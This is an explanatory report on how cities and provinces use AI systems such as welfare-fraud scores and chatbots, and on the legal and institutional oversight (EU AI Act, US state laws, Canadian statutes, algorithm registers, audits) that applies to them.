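# Oversight of AI systems used by cities and provinces

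## How cities and provinces use AI and who is meant to oversee them

Subnational governments, such as cities, counties, provinces and U.S. states, use artificial intelligence (AI) for many kinds of administrative work. Some uses are minor, such as captioning a public meeting. Others affect whether a family gets help with housing or whether an investigator looks into a welfare claim. Oversight depends on people outside the team that runs a system, who need to know that it exists, be able to test it and have the power to order changes. Councils, auditors, courts and privacy regulators had such powers over local government long before cities began to buy AI. However, most AI rules address national agencies, companies or model developers, and how far they apply to local governments varies widely from place to place.

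### What local governments do with AI

Benefits offices use AI mainly to decide which cases staff should look at. From April to July 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, an algorithm that identified which applications for social assistance were worth investigating. The model used 15 data points on matters such as housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*. New York City's child welfare agency ranks families by how likely they are to apply for a homeless shelter within twelve months, as one way of finding candidates for 100 housing vouchers. The city describes that model in the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), an annual list that included 86 tools for 2025.

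The same list has examples from resident services and inspections. The city's jails are trying out Pocketalk, a two-way translation device, with visitors and people in custody. The planning department uses language models to tag and summarise what residents said at neighbourhood meetings, and staff review the summaries before publication. Public chatbots such as the city's MyCity are also resident services. For inspections, the environmental department has since January 2025 used a tool that classifies vehicles by muffler noise, so it can pursue owners whose vehicles exceed the limit.

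In policing, the Italian city of Trento joined a research project to detect events that might endanger public security. The project analysed footage from the city's existing street cameras and sound from newly installed street microphones, according to *Italy*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch.

AI has spread more slowly in hiring. The Swedish municipality of Upplands-Bro lets an AI robot hold first-round job interviews and assess soft skills without regard to age or gender, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*. No Florida city advertises that it screens or ranks applicants with AI, according to the Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights* (2026). Cities there use AI for related tasks instead. Altamonte Springs, for example, has a chatbot that answers employees' questions from the personnel manual.

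These examples include two kinds of tool. Predictive scoring uses past records to estimate something about a person, place or case, and returns a number, a rank or a label. Generative tools produce new text, images or speech on request. New York's child welfare agency uses predictive scoring. It handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them. A model trained on some 815,000 past records estimates which children are most likely to suffer substantiated physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months, and the unit reviews the cases at the top of the ranking. An outsider with access to the data could count how often the predictions came true and compare the errors for different groups of families. Somebody checking translated conversations or summaries of public meetings has to read a sample and judge its quality, because there is no prediction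 to compare with what happened.

The line between generative and predictive AI is blurring. Education Week (2026) reported that a two-school district near Chicago screens résumés with an agent it built on Google's Gemini. The agent analyses how closely each candidate matches the posting. Gemini is a generative model, but predictive scoring used to do this job. For oversight, the use matters more than the technology. The same Gemini model appears in New York's list because a department once used it to make an app icon.

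*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty American cases and found that federal agencies used AI mostly for surveillance and enforcement, states used it for both support and gatekeeping in areas like welfare, and municipalities used it mainly for everyday services. Dedyaev chose the cases to find patterns, not to measure how common each use is, and sorted each system by its dominant function. Cities that run their own child protection or welfare offices, as New York and Amsterdam do, also have gatekeeping functions.

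### From developer to resident

Several parties usually handle an AI system before it affects anybody. A developer trains the model. A vendor builds a product around it and sells it, and a purchasing office agrees the terms. A department then uses the product, which makes it the deployer, the usual term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A caseworker reads the output, and a resident receives the decision. The developer and the vendor can be different companies. In New York, for example, ClearObject set up the city's flood detection tool on Google's cloud AI services. Amsterdam's Smart Check involved fewer parties at the start, because city officials built it themselves, but more people handled its output. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

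When an AI system contributes to a wrong decision, everyone involved can shift responsibility to someone else. If a family wrongly loses a benefit, the caseworker may have trusted the system's score, the department may have trusted the vendor's accuracy figures, and the purchasing office may have compared only prices. The bodies that could check them see different parts of the process.

| Link | What it controls | Who could check it |
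|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and model design | Higher tier of government, court |
| Vendor | Product features, contract terms, information given to the city | Purchasing office through the contract, data protection authority, court |
| Purchasing office | Which product the city buys, and on what conditions | Council, auditor |
| Department | Purpose, data, cut-off scores, staff instructions | Council, auditor, data protection authority, higher tier |
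| Caseworker | Weight given to the output in one case | Ombudsman, court |
| Resident | Whether to complain or appeal | None: the complaint sets the ombudsman or court in motion |

Councils vote on budgets, and some must also approve every contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study by Johnson, Silva and colleagues based on interviews with city employees, found that in other cities a purchase needs no vote. Auditors examine how an administration uses its money and powers. Many Dutch municipalities have a local court of audit (*rekenkamer*), an independent body that reports to the council. An ombudsman takes up individual residents' complaints and can usually recommend a remedy but not impose one.

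Data protection authorities enforce privacy law and can fine a city. In January 2024, Italy's authority, the Garante, fined Trento €50,000 over two AI surveillance projects and told it to delete the data. According to Rappler, this was the first time the Garante had sanctioned a local administration over data from AI tools, and it accepted that the city had acted in good faith. The Garante's powers cover the use of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Provincia Autonoma di Bolzano* records a €32,000 fine against the province in September 2025 over video surveillance and does not indicate that the province used AI.

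Courts can strike down the law that authorizes an AI system. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, the Hague District Court held in February 2020 that SyRI, a Dutch system for flagging welfare risks, violated the right to private and family life, and struck down the legislation behind it. A higher level of government can also inspect a lower one. New York State's comptroller audited how a New York City agency enforced the city's law on hiring software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

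*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) proposes joining such checks into one system, in which residents start a review by complaining, council committees approve any change in a tool's scope, and an independent body hears appeals. Oversight in Trento was less structured. Press reports prompted the regulator's investigation. Almost two years after the fine, two councillors asked in a written question (Comune di Trento, *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2025) whether the city had deleted the recordings and which budget line it had used to pay the fine.

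### Registers, impact assessments, bias audits and procurement

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses, with each one's purpose, data and safeguards. The department that runs an algorithm normally writes its entry.

An impact assessment is a written analysis of how a system may affect people and their rights, done before the system is used. Amsterdam carried out several for Smart Check, including one on data protection and one on human rights. The Garante noted that Trento carried out none for its surveillance projects.

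Under New York City's Local Law 144, a bias audit is an independent calculation of how a hiring tool's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

Public procurement is how a government buys goods and services, typically by publishing its requirements, scoring the bids and signing a contract. Alternative purchasing routes, which avoid competitive bidding, include small purchases on a city credit card, donations, free tools and new features in software the city already has.

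### Why local government differs

Cities and counties have fewer specialists than national agencies. Five of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied could not build AI themselves, even though the sample leaned towards large cities. *Between Hype and Reality* (Chu and Rouault, 2026) describes cities moving services online while their technical infrastructure aged and their workforces shrank. Governments that cannot build AI systems buy them and then depend on the sellers to explain them.

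Cities and provinces also have narrower legal powers than national governments. US states can pass their own AI laws, but cities and counties largely depend on powers granted by a higher government. A council that can refuse a company's contract often cannot regulate the company. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), cities control what they commission and buy, how they handle data, the rules for using AI in public facilities, and how residents can complain. Local offices also make decisions about individual people, so a weak model in a small benefits office can delay someone's rent payment.

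### Five ways a check can go missing

An oversight gap is a point where no outside check works on a system. A gap can arise in five ways: no rule covers the system, nobody knows about it, nobody examines it, nobody enforces the rule, or the vendor controls what matters. An invented case shows how these differ. A county of 80,000 people has a housing-benefit office with six caseworkers. The office's case-management software scores every application for fraud risk from 0 to 100, and an investigator must review any application above 70 before the county pays.

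At first, no rule covers the score. The county wrote its AI policy for chatbots, and the state's law applies only to systems that decide without a human, while here a caseworker signs every decision. Real definitions also exclude some tools. New York City agencies must report a tool only if it analyses data with AI or a similar method, makes or assists policy decisions, and materially affects the public. Walton (2026), in *AI is creeping into WNC governments*, reported that local policies also differ among cities and counties in western North Carolina.

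Suppose a state requires counties to register every tool that influences benefits. A county clerk asks the purchasing office what AI it has bought, and the office says none, because the software that scores benefits cases gained its AI in a routine update. Nobody who could check the tool knows about it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry into AI cameras in Milan after learning of them from a press article (Garante Privacy, 2025). Even a city's own technology staff can be unaware of a tool. One IT director told Johnson and colleagues that departments could buy tools below a price threshold without his office seeing the purchase. SHRM, an association for HR professionals, reported that a human resources lead at a US county fire department began drafting job descriptions with Microsoft Copilot without a formal rollout or committee, and that county guidance came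 later. In *Humans in the Loop*, Ramirez (2026) observed that it was not obvious to the public how much Nashville's local government used AI.

Next, a caseworker notices the score and the county registers the system, copying its purpose from the vendor's brochure. The entry is public, but nobody checks whether high scores identify false claims or just fall on applicants with irregular earnings. New York's technology office told the city council that it had no way to independently verify all agencies' submissions, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* found that Amsterdam's live pilot of Smart Check was biased and no more effective than caseworkers. The city shelved the project, but its register entry still states that Smart Check assesses applications better than a staff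 member and treats most groups more equally.

The state then orders a yearly test for bias, and the county misses the deadline. The responsible state office acts only on complaints, and it receives none because applicants who wait six weeks for their money do not know that a score caused the delay. As a result, nobody enforces the rule. Enforcement can also weaken without a change in the law. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI screening tools in January 2025, and an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that screen out protected groups without a stated intent to do so. The Florida League of Cities warns its members that job applicants can still sue them, citing a case against the software company Workday that about 14,000 people have joined. Private lawsuits can fill part of this gap if people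 learn that a tool has assessed them.

The county finally decides to run the test. It asks the vendor for error rates by age and nationality, and the vendor replies that they are proprietary. The contract predates the score and gives the county no right to test. Officials in several of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had asked for accuracy figures by demographic group and were refused. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked. The vendor supplied neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so staff had to devise their own measures.

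Fixing one gap in oversight can leave another open. The hypothetical county eventually had a rule, a register entry and a willing department, but it still could not tell whether its score was fair.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

Legal texts establish who owes which duty and which systems it covers, but they don't show whether a county has complied or whether its staff know about the rule.

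Registers list the AI tools that governments are willing to declare, in a form that lets readers compare departments and years. They omit tools that nobody reported and include only the details their fields cover. New York's reporting law, for example, does not explicitly require contract terms or subcontractors' names, and agencies need not disclose what they paid, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024).

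Auditors can often demand files and question staff, so audits are the best evidence of whether safeguards exist in practice. But an audit covers only the systems and period the auditor chose, and its findings do not extend to unaudited municipalities.

Compliance studies look at a rule from the outside, for instance by counting how many employers have posted a required audit. These counts are reliable but can be hard to interpret. When the regulated party decides whether the law applies to it, a missing audit can mean a violation or a lawful exemption, and outsiders cannot tell which, a problem researchers call null compliance.

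Interviews and surveys can show how decisions are made, including the informal steps that no document records. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees, whom they found through personal contacts and kept anonymous so that they could talk freely. Anonymity makes the accounts hard to verify, and recruiting through personal contacts makes them a weak guide to small towns. The study did not include vendors or residents.

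Case reports follow one system closely enough to show what went wrong and in what order. In the Amsterdam investigation, reporters had the models and the documentation, but privacy law barred the city from sharing data on real applicants, so city officials ran the reporters' tests on that data and returned only aggregate results. Few cities have allowed anything similar. Journalists and regulators also tend to pick systems that have already drawn suspicion, so even many case reports cannot show how often local AI fails.

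## Legal analysis: which AI rules bind a city or province

A municipality in the European Union must already obey the AI Act's bans, but most of its duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, or in August 2030 for many systems already in use. An American city may have no AI-specific duties unless its state or council has created them. In Canada, Quebec's privacy law covers municipal decisions that a computer makes alone, while Ontario's 2024 statute places no AI duties on a municipality until a regulation names that municipality. Older law on privacy, fair procedure and discrimination applies in all these places, whether or not a tool counts as AI.

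### What the EU AI Act requires of a public deployer

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state. It bans a few practices, sets its strictest remaining duties for high-risk AI systems, and requires some openness about chatbots and synthetic media. Public authorities count as deployers, with no exception for small ones. A city is also a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so under the high-risk rules it would have had the provider's duties of risk management, testing and technical documentation as well as the deployer's duties.

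Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses, including several that are ordinary municipal work: assessing eligibility for public assistance, filtering job applications, assigning pupils to schools, ranking emergency calls and some kinds of policing. The list does not include translating a conversation at a service counter or summarising a public meeting.

Annex III leaves some doubt about whether fraud scores are high-risk. It covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A city could argue that a score used only to pick files for investigation does none of these things. But the investigation is meant to establish whether the applicant is eligible, and a high score delays the payment. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task,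 but not if the system profiles people, as fraud scores do. A cautious city would therefore assume that the high-risk duties apply.

The provider must design the system so that a person can interpret its output, disregard it and stop it. The city must then assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if a serious risk appears. These duties still allow weak oversight. For example, if caseworkers have to justify every departure from a score but never their agreement with it, they have a good reason to accept the score even though they have the power to override it.

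Public bodies also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists this duty among the deployer obligations. The city must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups will be affected, what harm they risk, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the result to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, but does not need the regulator's approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the city copy or cross-reference parts of its data protection impact assessment, and requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template. This will save a small town some work, but a data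 protection assessment may contain little about, for example, whether people with irregular earnings wait longer for their money.

A public authority must register itself and its use of a high-risk system in an EU database, with summaries of its assessments. The entries are public, except those on law enforcement and migration. If the provider has not registered the system, the authority may not use it. Under the Act's text on SpringLex, a city must tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, and an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using one at the workplace. A person harmed by a decision made with such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act also allows national laws that are more favourable to workers, and this provision appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital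 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### When the duties start, and who can fine a city

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What begins for a municipality |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring; a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
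| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-generated text on matters of public interest |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on using AI to make intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including benefits and hiring |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for public-sector systems that were on the market or in service before December 2027 |

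The bans matter for welfare offices. One example of unacceptable social scoring in the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices is a welfare-fraud estimate that uses facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The AI literacy duty is now weaker. Cities must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

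The last date in the table could matter more than the one before it. A benefits score that a city starts using in November 2027 needs no fundamental rights assessment until August 2030, unless somebody significantly changes its design. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, later units of the same unchanged model share the grace period, so a city that bought the same product in 2028 could apparently wait as well. The article on registration is not in the postponed sections, but it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

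Under Article 99(8) of the AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so cities in different countries could break the same rule and face different consequences. The Dutch government's *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, a draft implementing act, would have the Dutch data protection authority supervise AI in benefits, hiring and policing. The authority could impose fines up to the AI Act's maximum, which is €15 million for breaches of most deployer duties. The draft's article on fines does not exempt municipalities. It also covers the fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation, neither of which is on the AI Act's own list of finable duties.

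The draft bill went out for consultation on 20 April 2026 and adds no national requirements to those of the AI Act, according to Conventus Law. Its text may still change, because the cabinet promised in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, to work the EU amendments into the bill where necessary. Members of the Tweede Kamer pointed out that the cabinet had accepted a later start than the AI Act prescribes, and asked whether the Commission might bring infringement proceedings. The fining powers depend on parliament passing the bill. A separate Dutch proposal would require algorithms to be registered.

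The Omnibus also allows cities and other deployers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. One of its recitals gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can keep certain groups from public services. But the new article does not require deployers to look for bias. Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can now obtain a city's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the city where necessary.

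### Federal and state law in the United States

The most detailed US rules on government AI cover only the federal government. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum uses a statutory definition of "agency" that covers executive departments, government corporations and similar federal bodies. The definition does not cover states or cities, and it expressly excludes the government of Washington, D.C. A county that spends federal grant money is still not a federal agency, although the law behind the grant may attach its own conditions.

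Several states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, but these laws also do not bind cities that use the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold for its duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). A city that puts a chatbot on its website does not train models on that scale. It may benefit indirectly from what the developer publishes, but a framework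 for preventing catastrophes will not show a housing office how often the chatbot misstates the rules on rent support.

Some state laws apply to local agencies, including Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition, which covers both state and local bodies. Before using the technology, an agency must notify its legislative body, publish an accountability report and hold community meetings. Trained staff must review results used in decisions with legal effects. The agency must also require the vendor to allow independent tests of its software's accuracy across different groups. Johnson and colleagues interviewed officials who had asked vendors for such figures and been refused, so this requirement addresses a known problem, though only for facial recognition.

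Texas has broader but less demanding rules. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bars government bodies, including city and county bodies, from certain kinds of social scoring and requires them to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Another 2025 law, SB 1964, requires local governments to adopt an AI code of ethics written by the state's Department of Information Resources.

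Employment law can bind a city without mentioning cities. Since January 2026, an Illinois employer commits a civil rights violation if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, if it uses zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, or if it doesn't tell employees that it is using AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The paper is written for companies, but the Illinois Human Rights Act, which these rules amend, defines municipalities and other political subdivisions as employers whatever their size. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on notice, so an Illinois town has to tell its employees about its use of AI without settled rules on how to do so.

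A state can also take decisions away from its cities. American cities draw their powers from state constitutions and statutes, and a valid state law prevails over an ordinance that conflicts with it. Sometimes the legislature writes the override into the statute, which lawyers call express preemption, and sometimes a court infers it because the ordinance contradicts state law or enters a field that the legislature meant to leave to state law alone. The Texas Act supersedes any local ordinance, resolution or rule "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". A company could use that clause to challenge a city's law on hiring software, and the wording is broad enough to raise doubts about whether a council can limit its own departments' use of AI. California's SB 53 has a much narrower clause that displaces only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a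 Californian city can still decide which chatbots its staff may use.

Federal politicians have also tried to limit state AI laws, but have been inconsistent about whether those limits cover rules on governments' own use of AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI systems or automated decisions. None of its exceptions was specifically for rules on a government's own purchases. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to draft legislation overriding them. The order bars that draft from overriding otherwise lawful state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI".

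The exception does not mention cities, but the reason for it seems to cover them, since a city that sets conditions for its own purchases is acting as a customer. Congress would have to settle the point. In any case, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still described states and municipalities as working out their own approaches without comprehensive national legislation, and found that enacted AI laws were few and limited in reach.

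### Rules a city makes for itself

City councils can fill part of this gap by adopting rules that bind their own administrations. This requires less legal power than regulating companies, because the councils are instructing their own staff.

Whether such a rule binds anyone depends on its wording. The City of Somerville (2019), in Massachusetts, made it unlawful for the city or its officials to "obtain, retain, access, or use" a face surveillance system or any information from one. The ban extends to contractors and vendors, so the police cannot avoid it by asking a company to run the search. Data from a forbidden search may not be used as evidence before bodies under the city's jurisdiction, which do not include the state's criminal courts. By contrast, the City of Berkeley's *The Berkeley Rule* (2026), a proposal that a council committee endorsed in January, "encourages" staff to consider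 ten principles, such as putting residents first and defending civil liberties, so an employee could ignore all ten without violating it.

Somerville's councillors introduced a broader draft in November 2026. It would regulate the city's use of AI and ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions, according to *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* (Cortez, 2026). California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, is milder on police reports. Police may write them with AI but must disclose this and keep the first draft. A ban is easier to check in one respect, because nobody has to judge whether a disclosure was adequate, but it also rules out uses that might save time without harm.

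Other councils were considering similar steps. The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026) reports that the council president in Portland, Oregon, proposed a one-year pause on new AI contracts and limits on expanding tools already in use, including one that police are testing to find child sexual abuse images on suspects' devices. A pause on contracts does not by itself cover free tools that employees sign up for. In North Adams, Massachusetts, the council president drew on other communities' ordinances to write a new chapter of the city code, and told a committee that she could find nothing like it in the country. According to iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems*, she had worked on the text for more than a year and offered it as a starting point.

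Boston shows the weakness of rules that a city has to enforce against itself. The city's ordinance (City of Boston, 2022) requires the mayor to send the council a use policy and an impact report for surveillance technology that the general policy does not already cover. According to *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026), police officials nevertheless acquired and used such tools several times without first getting the council's permission. In September 2026, all but one of the councillors signed on to amendments meant to stop this. Even under a stricter ordinance, the council would depend on the police department, or somebody outside it, to reveal what the department has bought.

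### Canada: a federal directive and two provincial statutes

Canada's best-known rule on government AI, the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, does not bind provinces or municipalities. The Treasury Board, which sets management rules for federal departments, has applied it since 2019. A department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four levels according to the likely effect on people. Higher levels require stricter safeguards, such as outside review of the system, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the assessment, give notice and explain decisions. The Directive covers systems that support an official's decision as well as those that replace it.

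Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 could cover municipalities. Its definition of a public sector entity includes them, along with school boards and children's aid societies. The Act provides for duties to inform the public about AI, set up an accountability framework, manage risks and ensure human oversight, but only for the entities and circumstances that regulations prescribe. Ontario brought the Act's cybersecurity provisions into force in January 2025 but has not yet done the same for the AI duties. Municipalities do not have to comply with these duties until they are in force and a regulation makes them apply to municipalities.

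Two other Ontario rules also apply only to provincial bodies. The province's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive binds ministries and provincial agencies. The bill that created the 2024 Act also made privacy impact assessments compulsory for provincial institutions, but it did not add this requirement to the separate privacy statute for municipalities. A newer rule does cover municipalities. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees, including municipalities, have had to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants.

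Quebec's rules already apply to municipalities. Section 65.2 of its access and privacy law for public bodies, in force since September 2023, covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The public body must tell the person that the decision was automated, at the latest when it gives them the decision. On request, it must disclose which personal information it used and the main factors behind the decision. It must also give the person a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Public bodies must assess the effects on privacy before they buy or build a system that handles personal information.

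The word "exclusively" limits section 65.2. If a caseworker signs every decision after a glance at the score, a municipality can argue that the section does not apply. The federal Directive would cover the same arrangement in a federal department. Municipal residents in Quebec therefore get the narrower definition, although their municipalities have fewer specialists than federal departments.

### Older laws that apply without mentioning AI

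Data protection law is the main constraint in Europe. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a city needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and must assess high-risk processing in advance. Article 22 restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. A city whose investigators follow a fraud score almost every time therefore cannot safely assume that a human signature takes the decision outside Article 22. American cities face no general equivalent, because the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute and state consumer privacy laws usually exempt government bodies.

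Administrative law requires public bodies to decide fairly and give reasons. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that authorities relying on AERIUS, software for calculating nitrogen pollution, had to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind its results so that people could challenge them. In the United States, the Constitution's due process clause imposes similar duties. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by New York City residents, established that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. In 2017 a federal court in Texas allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due process claim against their school district because they had no meaningful way to check the scores it gave them using a vendor's secret formula.

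Anti-discrimination law covers cities as employers and service providers, but its force depends on what a claimant must prove. Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination by recipients of federal funds, including most local governments. Since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), however, private plaintiffs under Title VI have had to prove intent. An applicant therefore cannot win a Title VI suit by showing only that a scoring system flags one racial group more often.

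One could conclude that cities need no special AI law. General rules apply whatever the technology, so a city cannot escape them by arguing that a spreadsheet or a simple formula is not AI. Courts and regulators know how to apply these rules and have done so, for example in the SyRI judgment and the fine against Trento. Connecticut has partly taken this approach to hiring with SB5, whose rules on hiring tools take effect in October 2027. The law makes clear that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim and allows evidence of anti-bias testing to count, but it does not require bias audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation.

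General law mostly provides a remedy after harm has occurred, and only if someone knows what caused it. The Houston teachers could sue because the district had given them their scores, but an applicant whose rent support arrives six weeks late has no such document. A hearing determines whether the city treated one person correctly and can leave the error rate across thousands of files unexamined. Data protection assessments take place before a system is used, which makes European general law stronger here than American law, but cities usually do not have to publish them.

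General law is therefore better for stopping a known AI system than for discovering an unknown one. Notice and registration duties under the AI Act would help with discovery. They add less on testing, because the city itself has no duty to measure bias and has to rely largely on what the provider has done.

### One fraud score in three cities

Suppose a Dutch city, an Ontario municipality and New York City each buy the invented county's fraud score and use it for social assistance. As before, an investigator must look at any application that scores above 70 out of 100 before the office pays, and a caseworker signs every final decision. The Dutch city runs social assistance under national law, the Ontario municipality delivers the provincial programme Ontario Works, and New York City is among the minority of American cities that run their own welfare offices.

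| Stage | Dutch city | Ontario municipality | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use, under general law | Find a legal basis for the data; complete a data protection impact assessment | Check that municipal privacy law allows this use of the data | Check federal and state benefit rules, including who may decide a claim |
| Before use, under AI rules | For a new product from 2 December 2027: fundamental rights impact assessment, EU database entry, trained overseers | Nothing until a regulation names municipalities | No general duty to assess or test the score |
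| During use | Tell people how the city uses their data; under the high-risk rules also monitor the system, keep logs and tell applicants about the AI | Take reasonable steps to keep data accurate; let people see and correct their records | Report the tool in the city's yearly list if it meets the definition |
| After a refusal | Give reasons; handle an objection, then a court appeal; under the AI Act explain the system's role on request | Review the decision internally; then the applicant can appeal to the Social Benefits Tribunal | Send written notice; the applicant can ask for a state fair hearing |
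| Outside bodies that can step in | Data protection authority, courts, local court of audit | Privacy commissioner, ombudsman, human rights tribunal | Courts, state hearing officers, state and city comptrollers |

If all three start in December 2026, the difference between them is smaller than it appears in the table. The Dutch city's system would be in service before the high-risk rules begin, so the city would have until August 2030 to comply unless the system's design changes significantly. Until then, the main rules for the city are the GDPR, Dutch administrative law and the AI Act's bans. These are still more demanding than the rules for the other two, because the city has to examine in advance whether the processing is necessary and proportionate.

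In the Dutch city, the caseworker's signature helps keep the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR, provided that the caseworker really weighs the case. In Ontario and New York, removing the caseworker would not trigger any AI-specific duty to assess the system first, though benefit rules on who may decide a claim could prevent this removal.

Delay is the most likely harm in this example, and applicants have the least protection against it. Most of the rights in the table apply only once there is a decision, and an applicant waiting for an investigator has not received one. If the decision takes too long, a New York applicant can request a hearing and a Dutch applicant can challenge the delay. Neither remedy requires the city to mention the score. Only the AI Act's notice duty would require that, and compliance can wait until 2030 for a system bought in 2026.

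## Inventories: what algorithm registers list and what they miss

Most legal duties to tell people when AI is used in their own case have not taken effect yet. Until they do, residents who want to know which systems their city uses depend largely on algorithm registers. The Dutch national register held 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, about 62% of them from municipalities. Nobody knows how complete the register is, because nobody has counted the algorithms that Dutch governments use.

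### What an entry contains

Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, the welfare model it piloted in 2023, gives much the same kinds of information as Helsinki's entry for Talbotti, a customer service chatbot.

| Field | Smart Check, Amsterdam | Talbotti, Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find applications for social assistance that are worth investigating | Answer questions about invoices and the city's financial services at any hour |
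| Data | 15 data points on matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits | Sample questions from city staff; conversation logs, which the city deletes after six months |
| Supplier | None: city staff built it | IBM, whose Watson Assistant runs in a Frankfurt data centre |
| Fairness | Treats most groups more equally than staff do, according to the city | Works only in Finnish and cannot correct misspellings, which may hinder non-native speakers |
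| Human role | One employee checks a flagged application, another investigates, a third decides | Staff read logs and feedback and write new answers; users can switch to a live adviser |
| Risks | Several impact assessments, including on data protection and human rights | Users may type in personal data; the system deletes identity numbers and email addresses |

The purpose and data fields let applicants work out whether a system could affect them and which of their records to check. Helsinki also gives the name, phone number and email address of someone to ask. Its fairness field is useful because it identifies the people the chatbot serves badly.

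The entries are weaker on performance. Helsinki measures the share of questions that Talbotti answers correctly but does not publish the figure. Amsterdam has not corrected its claim about equal treatment since the biased live pilot. New York City's list also reports that the child welfare agency used 205,241 past records to test its model for predicting severe harm, but omits the result.

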